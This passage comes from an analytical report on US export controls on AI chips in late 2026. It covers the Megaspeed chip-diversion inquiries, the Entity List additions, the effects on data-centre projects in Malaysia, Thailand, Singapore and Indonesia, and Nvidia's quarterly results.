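The Chinese government had already criticised the American guidance of 31 May on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, although lawyers saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The day after Kratsios accused Moonshot, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools, and credited the country's progress in AI partly to self-reliance. In the remarks that Caijing reported, Lin did not address the claim about chips in Thailand.

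Beijing could also retaliate. BIS released the November rule days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Rhodium Group thinks concern about Chinese retaliation is one reason Washington may not fully enforce its controls. If so, Aolani's lenders would have to assess relations between the two governments as well as the chances of a licence.

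## Megaspeed and the suspicion of diversion

Megaspeed, like Aolani, is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. American investigators have been looking into it since 2024, and it has become the best-known case of suspected chip diversion from Southeast Asia to China. No court or government has publicly established that any of its chips went to China, and Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

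Before 19 November 2026, it was generally lawful for Megaspeed to keep its chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company. Moving the chips to China without a licence would have been diversion, which was already illegal. Megaspeed's ownership also matters, because the original sales could have broken the 2023 rule on buyers with Chinese parent companies even if no chips were moved.

### Ownership and assets

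Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters story that draws on business filings. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed's shares. Reuters does not say who owns Swiftdata. The same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies, and one of them joined Megaspeed's board in November 2023.

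These changes came within weeks of the 2023 rule. The timing could be a coincidence, and no authority has publicly said that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

The filings also did not reliably show who ran the company, so a server maker that checked only the register of directors would have missed Alice Huang's role. She stopped being managing director in November 2023, but *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes her as chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" at the time of its investigation, which began in 2025.

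Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, with an after-tax loss of $20 million. No official count of its chips is public. At the price reported for Aolani's racks, $3 billion would buy about 600 of them, more than Aolani planned for ByteDance. This is only a rough upper limit, because assets can include cash, deposits and money owed to the company, and much of what Megaspeed bought in 2024 was probably older hardware.

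It is unclear who paid for all this. AsiaOne reports that Megaspeed spent only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024. If the figure is right, either suppliers or lenders must have financed most of the equipment, or much of the $3 billion was not equipment Megaspeed had bought for its own use. The Straits Times has since traced a financing link between Megaspeed and the Chinese internet group Alibaba through units in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a headline accompanying *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026). Chinese money would not by itself make Megaspeed a Chinese-headquartered company or show that its chips had left Malaysia.

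Megaspeed advertises two data centres, where it offers access to H100 servers and GB200 NVL72 racks. It describes itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner.

### The inquiries

At least five inquiries have dealt with Megaspeed or with its former chief executive's connection to Nvidia.

| Who is investigating | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Possible crimes in connection with Megaspeed | Open, with no charges known |
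| US Commerce Department | Possible export-control violations | Reportedly paused while Justice leads |
| Singapore police and customs | Possible false declarations about servers | Open against Megaspeed and six people |
| Megaspeed, through an American law firm | Its chips and its compliance with export rules | No result known |
| Nvidia | Whether foreign intelligence targeted Jensen Huang | Announced on 8 November, with no result known |

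The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

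The departments have not published the agents' findings. Such visits are meant to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. But according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the servers under investigation in Singapore had gone on to Malaysia, so if the agents visited only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could not have counted them.

Whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce investigation is in dispute. 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026) recounts a New York Times report of 9 November 2026 that Commerce stopped its work in 2025 and passed the case to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and cited the approval of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials denied that anyone senior had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes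 the pause to a Justice Department request.

A week after the New York Times report, the two departments issued their joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate information. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads the statement as a rebuttal of reports that the investigation had stalled. But the departments did not mention the general counsel or a pause, and wrote only that Justice took the lead after the June visit. That is compatible with Commerce having stopped its own work. Civil investigators often step back when prosecutors take over a case, so a pause would not show that Nvidia had obtained it.

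### Singapore's case

Singapore's police and customs began investigating in February 2025. They say they were not acting at another country's request and learned of American interest in Megaspeed only when BIS visited in June.

The two governments are enforcing different laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police are investigating whether companies made false declarations when they bought the servers, not whether sending them to China broke American rules. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the companies exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police were trying to find out whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. Renting the servers to a Chinese company over a network would not have required moving them.

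To prove a false declaration, the police need records from the servers' origin and final destination. They asked for information about Supermicro, which the ministry says gave "limited cooperation". Singaporean officials raised this with the American authorities in July 2025 and have repeated the request several times since September 2025, but the ministry says they have received little help.

This is hard to reconcile with the joint statement, in which the American departments praise their own record against chip smugglers. They may have had good reasons to withhold material, since prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence during a criminal investigation. But as a result, Singapore has struggled to get records from a company in the United States, while the US government has treated Singapore as a diversion risk.

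In February 2026 the Singapore police found too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they gave her a stern warning because they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began, which may be one reason it has taken so long.

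### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed said on 12 November that it had cooperated with American inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) adds that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls. The company welcomed "appropriate scrutiny", according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Three days later, Megaspeed told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and no longer had any role there.

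If the lawyers' census matched every chip that Megaspeed had bought to a machine in one of its data centres, it would be hard to keep suspecting the company of sending chips to China. Missing chips would need an explanation, though Megaspeed could have sold some of them lawfully to a buyer in Malaysia. The census would provide little evidence about rentals, which leave the chips in place. Its value also depends on whether investigators can check the results, since Megaspeed is paying for it.

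Nvidia's clearest response was to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Commerce had asked for its records. The joint statement does not give a reason, and a company might well cut off a customer under investigation without having found any wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that a shareholder has since sued Jensen Huang and other Nvidia officers and directors over statements related to Megaspeed.

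### The Entity List

On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in the diversion of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS did not say a diversion had happened. BIS didn't have to, because it can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses such a risk, which is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

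The listing had little effect on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, since Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier. It matters more for other suppliers and for keeping Megaspeed's existing machines running.

One of the other companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, which Reuters identified as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted chips covered by American restrictions and that it would use every legal means to defend its reputation. As a subsidiary of a Chinese company, Apex would already have needed a licence to receive advanced chips. The listing extends that requirement to everything else it buys from American suppliers.

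### Prosecutions in Singapore and the United States

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation in buying servers. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors charged three of the people on 27 February 2025. AsiaOne describes the case against the four as unrelated to Megaspeed. The Ministry of Home Affairs gave no value for the servers and mentioned no convictions.

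The American total is larger. The Department of Justice says it has charged 17 people under the Trump administration in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth "billions of dollars". Even at $2 billion, that averages more than $300 million per investigation. The department did not break the total down by country, so some of the chips may not have gone to or through Southeast Asia. It also did not say how many of the defendants had been convicted.

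The total probably includes the co-founder of Supermicro and two other people whom American prosecutors charged in March 2026. Singapore has not said whether its questions about Supermicro concern the same servers. In a fraud case like Singapore's, the buyer may have deceived the seller, so police interest in a server maker's records does not imply that the company did anything wrong.

Prosecutions are an uneven measure of where diversion happens, because governments that investigate more bring more cases. Singapore's openness about its cases may have made it seem riskier than a country with no investigations. But the cases that reach court probably cover only part of the trade.

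### The evidence for the choice of countries

The case for including Singapore and Malaysia is fairly strong. Companies bought servers through Singapore and shipped them to Malaysia, and police in one of the two countries have spent nearly two years trying to learn where they went next. The length of that investigation shows how hard it can be to trace a server after it arrives, though it doesn't prove that these servers reached China.

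The public evidence for Thailand is weaker. BIS put Megaspeed's Thai company on the Entity List, but again only because of a risk. Moonshot AI has been accused of training a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which is different from moving chips to China.

Indonesia is even harder to explain. Bot Mutiny's account of the Entity List rule lists three companies under Malaysia, three under Singapore, one under Thailand and none under Indonesia. One of the Malaysian entries, PT Megaspeed International, has the prefix of an Indonesian limited company, which may indicate a connection to Indonesia. ByteDance was also considering a cluster in Indonesia, but it planned to use the chips there. Neither the Megaspeed case nor the official prosecution totals offer any evidence for Brazil.

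BIS may have confidential evidence about all five countries. It may also have included countries with few known cases because it wanted to act before buyers moved their orders there from Singapore and Malaysia. If so, Japan's absence is odd, because Nvidia's customer checks also focused on Japan. Japan is a close American ally with its own export controls, so BIS may have weighed each government's cooperation as well as each country's record of diversion.

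### Jensen Huang's resignation and the timing of the rule

Megaspeed returned to the news in late October, when press reports said American authorities suspected Alice Huang of helping China get around the chip controls. They also included an allegation that she was a Chinese spy who had targeted Jensen Huang. The Justice Department has not determined whether she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to 黃, and Beijing denies the allegation. Singapore said it had never investigated her for espionage.

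Nvidia announced on 8 November that it was examining whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned as chief executive, president and board member on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. BIS released the November rule on 16 November. The board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, the same day BIS filed the Entity List rule.

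The Straits Times' Reuters report on the halt gives the order of these events without claiming that one caused another. No published document or named official has connected the rule to the affair, and BIS does not mention Megaspeed in its summary of the rule. The administration was already working on the rule by August, before the October reports.

The Megaspeed affair could still have hastened the rule's release. The industry had expected the rule as early as September, but it came out only when Megaspeed was front-page news, on the same day, Washington time, as the joint statement on the company. The administration had been accused of acting slowly against one suspected smuggler, which gave it an obvious reason to look tough. But President Trump was also about to travel to China, and officials may have wanted the rule out before the trip, or may simply have finished it then.

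There is better circumstantial evidence that publicity hastened the Entity List decision. American agents had visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and 吳 mentions reports in the Financial Times and elsewhere that Commerce had delayed listing the company. Megaspeed was on the list within two weeks of Huang's resignation, but no official has said that publicity was the reason.

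## Data-centre projects in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

How much a data centre in Southeast Asia loses from the halt depends on who owns it and who rents it. American cloud companies should lose the least, because they need no country licence to equip their own sites. Local owners, and owners from third countries such as Japan, need a licence for every AI server, even if all their customers are local banks. Projects built for a large Chinese tenant also need a data-centre licence, and the tenant may leave before the licence arrives.

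Some companies are hard to assign to a single country. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, has a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. According to Tan, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Singapore's Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips there on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Operator | Country | Owner and tenants | Position in early December 2026 |
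|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Malaysia, Thailand | American-owned | Exempt from the country licence; no delay known |
| YTL Power | Malaysia | Locally owned, with a reported Chinese user | New servers need licences; shares fell before the rule |
| Singtel | Singapore | Locally owned | New servers need licences; no delay known |
| Aolani | Malaysia | Singapore company building for ByteDance | Needs two licences; loan in doubt |
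| Indosat | Indonesia | Telecoms company with a reported Chinese user | May need a licence to keep serving that user |

### Malaysia's boom

Malaysia has the most at stake, with more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in the region's five main growth markets in September 2025, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025). Cheap land and electricity attracted Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba. Johor gained most because Singapore, across a narrow strait, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has allowed only limited growth since. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story, puts total investment in Malaysia since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

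Of Malaysia's 117 approved projects, 55 were operating in November. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the approved projects' combined maximum demand at about 23,500 megawatts, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Peak demand across all of peninsular Malaysia was about 20,000 megawatts in 2024. Teoh gives the country's data-centre capacity as 1,400 megawatts, which is presumably what is already running and would be about 6 per cent of the approved maximum. Neither Johari's figure nor Teoh's separates AI servers from ordinary ones.

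In the first nine months of 2026 the Malaysian government approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved. Data centres had accounted for RM1.25 billion in the whole of 2021. Approvals seem to have slowed before the November rule. They came to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, an average of almost RM48 billion a quarter, which leaves less than RM28 billion for the third quarter. One large project can change a quarter's total, so the drop may not mean much.

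Malaysia's data-centre industry is now big enough to affect the country's national accounts. Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* cites central bank figures for the second quarter of 2026, when services grew 5.9 per cent, partly because of demand from data centres.

About half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates that Teoh cites. This is hard to check because Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. For Southeast Asia as a whole, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of capacity with links to China at about 32 to 63 per cent. The wide range suggests that the share depends heavily on what counts as a link, which could be a Chinese owner, a Chinese tenant or a Singapore reseller with Chinese customers.

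The share of Chinese business is also a poor guide to the number of advanced chips. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian sites host social media and online shopping as well as AI. Much of that work runs on ordinary servers, and BIS exempts recommender systems from the data-centre licence requirement.

Nvidia already limited its cloud partners' Chinese business before the rule. Teoh reports that it requires them to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Under that cap, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what BIS now allows without a licence.

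### The effects of a missing server

If servers arrive late, a data-centre company that borrowed to build must pay interest while it has no computing power to sell. Suppose a company in Johor has put up a building for 500 racks of Blackwell chips, the size of the cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so the racks need about 60 megawatts, plus more for cooling. At a typical cost of about $10 million per megawatt, the building and its electrical equipment would cost around $600 million without servers. If the company borrowed it all at 7 per cent, a six-month delay would cost about $21 million in interest.

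A six-month delay is realistic. In mid-November, before the rule and the reported halt, bankers told Teoh that half of Malaysia's data-centre financing had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months, until Washington made its policy clear. One executive at a local investment bank said operators still saw more demand than supply, but could offer no computing power if the chips couldn't come in.

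Lenders also worry about investigations. "The moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you," the same executive said. A data centre with a lawful plan to serve local customers might therefore struggle to borrow if one of its existing tenants is under suspicion.

The chief executive of Olive Tree Property Consultants told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". Projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules could have trouble getting money. The industry already faced questions about financing and returns before the rule, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

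Power contracts are a less obvious problem. Data centres reserve electricity years ahead because grid companies have to build substations and lines. A Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed for large amounts of power in advance to fix the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The profit from fixing the price could exceed the penalty for not using the electricity.

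The same anonymous source estimated that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is roughly the share the source said was reserved for Chinese clients, so the estimate seems to be a worst case in which nearly all the Chinese business disappears and nobody else takes the space. If operators had reserved more power than they expected to need, some of that capacity would not have been built even without the halt. The grid company could still end up with expensive equipment and too few customers to pay for it.

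A builder can usually finish the hall it is working on, but the owner may postpone the next one. How much this hurts the builder depends on its clients. In July 2025, when Washington was considering an earlier set of restrictions on Malaysia, EdgeProp reported that analysts thought Sunway Construction would suffer most from delays, because nearly half of its data-centre contracts came from large non-American operators. The analysts expected less harm to Gamuda, which worked mainly for American technology companies and had RM2.7 billion of data-centre work, 7 per cent of its outstanding orders. Both order books have probably changed since then, but the difference in clients would matter even more under the November rule. BIS exempted only American companies in November, whereas the 2025 draft, according to EdgeProp, contained a concession for companies from the United States and a few dozen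 friendly countries.

Local server assemblers are also exposed. Shares in NationGate, a Malaysian company that builds high-end servers, fell 14 per cent in a day on news of the 2025 draft. The draft never took effect, so the fall reflected investors' fear rather than lost sales.

YTL Power, the listed company that holds YTL's data centres, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, before the rule came out. Investors were trying to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed. An analyst told Teoh that if Megaspeed accounted for a large share, YTL might have trouble enforcing its contracts and finding other customers. The cost of the halt itself to YTL is unclear because the company has not published a figure for delayed servers.

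### The Malaysian government's response

Malaysia has been under pressure from Washington over chips since at least early 2025. That March, Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there, according to Fortune (2025). Zafrul set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. In July 2025 the government began to require permits for American AI chips leaving the country.

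Malaysia still requires no licence to import AI chips, which helps to explain why Johari had to ask Washington for the importers' names on 1 December. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for exit permits, and without a record of imports the government can't tell which chips have gone missing.

BIS may soon be able to help identify buyers, because sellers now have to name them when they apply for country licences. But the applications will cover only new shipments. Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors probably have the best records of chips already in Malaysia.

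On 12 November Johari said Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). If the law also required data centres to disclose their chips, and perhaps their tenants, Malaysia could compile its own list of them. The government is not known to have published a draft.

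Malaysia's treatment of Megaspeed changed quickly in November. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because Malaysia had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry said its visits to data centres used by Speedmatrix were routine and didn't mean it had cleared the company. On 24 November, after BIS put Speedmatrix and six other companies on the Entity List, the ministry had the investment authority tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

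Malaysia's advice went further than American law strictly requires, since an Entity List entry doesn't by itself forbid a Malaysian operator to rent space to the listed company. The advice protects operators from suspicion, but any that follow it must give up a paying tenant, and Tan does not mention compensation.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a firmer line with Washington. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had put its position to President Trump at a meeting in Manila, and to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Malaysia would accept that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But it would not agree to keep out companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest and make chips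 for their own markets.

Anwar's remarks do not settle the problem with the data centres. He was talking about chips that leave Malaysian factories, whereas the November rule concerns AI servers that arrive from abroad, and BIS mentions no such condition on Malaysian-made chips in its summary of the rule. He may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks. Either way, his remarks suggest that Malaysia values its chip industry most. That industry is much older than the data-centre boom, and Anwar said the country had "no other choice" if it wanted the industry to advance.

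Anwar also said the American condition was subject to "existing agreements", without naming them. One is probably the trade agreement Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025, in which it agreed to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. That commitment would make it awkward for Malaysia to defend a data centre that ignored the November rule. Thailand and Indonesia also agreed to trade frameworks with the United States in 2025 that mention cooperation on export controls in more general terms.

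### Thailand

Thailand's planned data-centre projects are worth about 750 billion baht, or more than $20 billion, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). This investment total doesn't show how many projects need AI servers or are for Chinese tenants. Large amounts of equipment were already arriving before the rule. Thailand had a record current-account deficit for the month of October as data-centre imports surged, according to another Thailand Business News story.

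Thailand's Board of Investment, which approves the projects, said the rule would not affect the country because the main digital investors were American companies with proper reporting standards, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). The central bank expected a limited impact, though Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) describes its forecast as conditional.

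The Thai government's review put the share of chip imports at 0.7 per cent, according to a headline in The Nation Thailand. This probably refers to chips that Thailand buys directly from the United States. If so, it is a poor guide to the country's exposure, because most AI servers come from factories elsewhere and BIS requires a licence for those too.

The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, was more worried. According to a later bangkokbiznews story, it warned in early December that the rule would disrupt the 750 billion baht of projects, and sorted them into three risk groups by how much they depended on the technology and how close they were to Chinese companies. The Board of Investment could be right about its biggest investors and the institute about the rest.

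A Thai industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expected Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud to have the least trouble. Thai operators would take longer to buy chips and would have to find out who owned their customers and whether those customers passed computing power on to others. These checks would require new software and staff who understand American regulations, which a small operator can afford less easily than Amazon can.

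According to the source, an operator that has to turn customers away may also be left with idle chips, which lose value as fast as busy ones. Suppose a Thai company rents out 90 per cent of its chips, including 30 per cent to Chinese companies, and needs to rent out 70 per cent to cover its costs. If it loses the Chinese companies, it falls to 60 per cent and starts to lose money. Hosting that does not use advanced AI chips should continue as before.

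The only public allegation of Chinese AI training in Thailand concerns the GB300 cluster that an American official linked to Moonshot AI. The cluster's owner is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is one of the companies that the Board of Investment considers transparent. No public list shows which Thai projects have missed a delivery since the halt.

### Singapore

Singapore has little room for large AI data centres. Its government counted more than 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, about as much as Malaysia has now, and planned to allow at least 300 megawatts more in the following years. It has not published how much of this capacity AI servers use or Chinese companies rent.

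The halt therefore probably hurts Singapore more as a base for cloud companies than as a location for chips. Aolani and Megaspeed are both Singapore companies whose main hardware is, or would be, in Malaysia. DayOne, ByteDance's largest supplier, also has its headquarters in Singapore and large sites in Johor. It grew out of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, which kept a minority stake. That stake does not make DayOne Chinese-headquartered, but BIS has told exporters to look for Chinese ownership of any size, so DayOne's suppliers will probably have to answer questions about it.

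Singtel, Singapore's national telecoms company, rents out Nvidia chips. In mid-November it said that Jensen Huang's resignation had not affected its chip supply, according to a headline that accompanies Teoh's article. It said this before the rule, and has not publicly said whether the halt delayed any of its orders. New AI servers for its data centres in Singapore now need a licence, however its customers use them.

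Singapore's government has mostly stressed cooperation. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it was working with the United States on enforcing chip controls. But he also called American claims that Singapore had excess capacity "misguided and wrong". Those claims seem to belong to a separate trade dispute, but it matters here because BIS has raised the possibility of import restrictions.

### Indonesia

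Less is public about Indonesia than about the other three countries. Chinese demand has helped bring billions of dollars of AI investment to Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*, which retells the Financial Times report. There is no reliable public estimate of the capacity of Indonesia's AI data centres or the share used by Chinese tenants.

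ByteDance was considering a cluster in March 2026. Earlier, in November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. At 40,000 TPP per chip, that cluster has more than seven times the computing power that BIS allows without a licence. If INF Tech was using it before 19 November and wants to continue, Indosat has until 17 February to get a licence. The halt does not remove the chips already in Indonesia, but it can prevent Indosat from adding more.

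Megaspeed also has a presence in Indonesia. BIS considers PT Megaspeed International a diversion risk and listed it under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry said it was not a Malaysian entity, and Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

Indonesia's government is not known to have responded to the halt. It may have less reason to hurry than Malaysia, since fewer of its projects are far enough along that missing servers would leave a building empty. Brazil, the fifth country BIS named, is outside the reported halt but faces the same country licence requirement.

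### The warning to governments

In its summary of the November rule, BIS doesn't explain what it means by countries that "tolerate evasion". A government that wants to avoid the threatened import restrictions, licence requirements or lower export-control status therefore can't be sure whether it must search for illegal rentals or only avoid protecting them.

New licence requirements for chips would add little in the five countries, which already face such requirements. They would matter more to countries not on the list, such as Vietnam or the Philippines, if those countries took in the projects that Malaysia lost.

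A lower status could be much more serious for Malaysia. A country's group in the export regulations determines, among other things, which exemptions sellers can use. If Malaysia moved to a lower group, sellers might need licences for many kinds of electronics and machinery that they can now send there freely. Malaysian factories, which package and test chips for much of the world, depend on such equipment.

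Import restrictions would also hurt those factories, because the United States is one of their largest customers. BIS has some influence over such restrictions because it runs the investigations that allow a president to impose them on national-security grounds. A Malaysian minister forced to choose between a few Chinese-tenanted data centres and the country's electronics exports would probably give up the data centres, so the threat may work even if BIS never carries it out.

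It is harder to say whether Malaysia has done enough to be safe. Washington could point out that in March 2025 it asked for checks on every Nvidia shipment, and that Malaysia still had no list of importers 20 months later. Malaysia could answer that it requires exit permits, is checking past shipments with customs and has told operators to exclude the blacklisted companies, and that the United States knows the importers' names but had not shared them by 1 December. Singapore has made a similar complaint about the Megaspeed investigation.

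American demands may also grow. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that members of Congress want to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. Wen says the region appeals to investors partly because it is willing to do business with both Washington and Beijing. A government that has to police Chinese tenants for the United States is less neutral, which weakens that appeal.

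### Relocation or American replacements

Some people expect American companies, which already have the land, the money and the exemption, to take over the business that local operators lose. The Nation Thailand cites analysts who think corporate customers may move to American clouds because these can get the newest chips more reliably. The Business Times said in a headline that the rule would tilt Malaysia's data centres towards "American giants".

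But they too would need a data-centre licence to serve the large Chinese tenants, and could not easily replace those tenants. Companies in Europe or America may prefer chips closer to home. American companies also tend to design their own data centres, so a half-finished hall that a local operator planned for a Chinese tenant may not suit them. They seem more likely to expand their own sites than to rescue many of the stalled projects.

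Others may try to leave the region. Moonshot's reported interest in Europe and Xiaohongshu's planned site in South Korea suggest that Chinese companies are at least considering it. The data-centre licence requirement would still apply to them there, so moving would help only those that stay under the threshold. A local cloud company with no Chinese customers would gain more from moving, because it could buy chips without a licence in a country outside the five. But it would have to leave behind its main assets, its building and power connection.

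Relocation may not solve the delivery problem. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026), datelined Taipei, 5 December, refers to a global freeze and reports that Nvidia has told its suppliers and manufacturing partners to stop shipments immediately. Nvidia has not publicly confirmed a halt beyond the four countries. If the halt is wider, a project that moved from Johor to Vietnam could still be waiting for the same servers.

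Operators could fill some of the empty halls with Chinese chips instead. The Thai industry source expected Chinese cloud providers in Thailand to consider them. This would suit Beijing, which wants more customers for domestic chips. But in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, so a local operator that installed Huawei servers in place of the missing Nvidia ones might find it harder to get a licence for Nvidia servers later.

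## Nvidia's sales and share price

The halt probably affects a few per cent of Nvidia's sales at most, though outsiders can only estimate the share because Nvidia doesn't publish figures for where its servers end up. Nvidia may be able to sell much of the held equipment to other customers while its chips remain scarce.

### The November results

Nvidia published its results on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the rule. Revenue in the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent from a year earlier, and net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. Of this, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies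 and other businesses. These customers presumably include Southeast Asia's local cloud companies.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 per cent, for the quarter to 31 January 2027, which has 14 weeks, one more than usual. It assumed that it would sell no data-centre computing equipment in China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of its Hopper products, which include the H100 and H200 chips, there in the previous three months (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*). It isn't known to have lowered the forecast for lost sales in Southeast Asia.

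Nvidia also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the following fiscal year to about 75 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Its managers would probably have been more cautious if they had expected to lose many sales because of the November rule. But the text of the rule had been published only a day earlier, and the halt was not yet public.

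Nvidia's next quarterly filing, which should have given more detail about its risks and revenue, was due on 4 December. Three days earlier, its finance chief, Colette Kress, had said the company was "well into completing" it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Nvidia missed a quarterly deadline for the first time since 2006. An extension gives it until 9 December to file. Its most recent quarterly filing covers the three months to July, well before the rule.

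### Why the regional figures don't show where servers go

When a Malaysian cloud company orders servers for Johor from a foreign supplier, Nvidia's figures do not count the chip sales as Malaysian revenue. If the supplier is a Taiwanese assembler, Nvidia sells it the chips and bills its Singapore office. Until 2025, Nvidia would have counted this as revenue from Singapore, but it now counts it as revenue from Taiwan, where the assembler has its headquarters. If the supplier is Dell, the revenue counts as American.

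In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 broke down that year's revenue by billing address, and the next annual report broke down the same revenue by headquarters. edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces the table from the later report.

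| Place | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not shown separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
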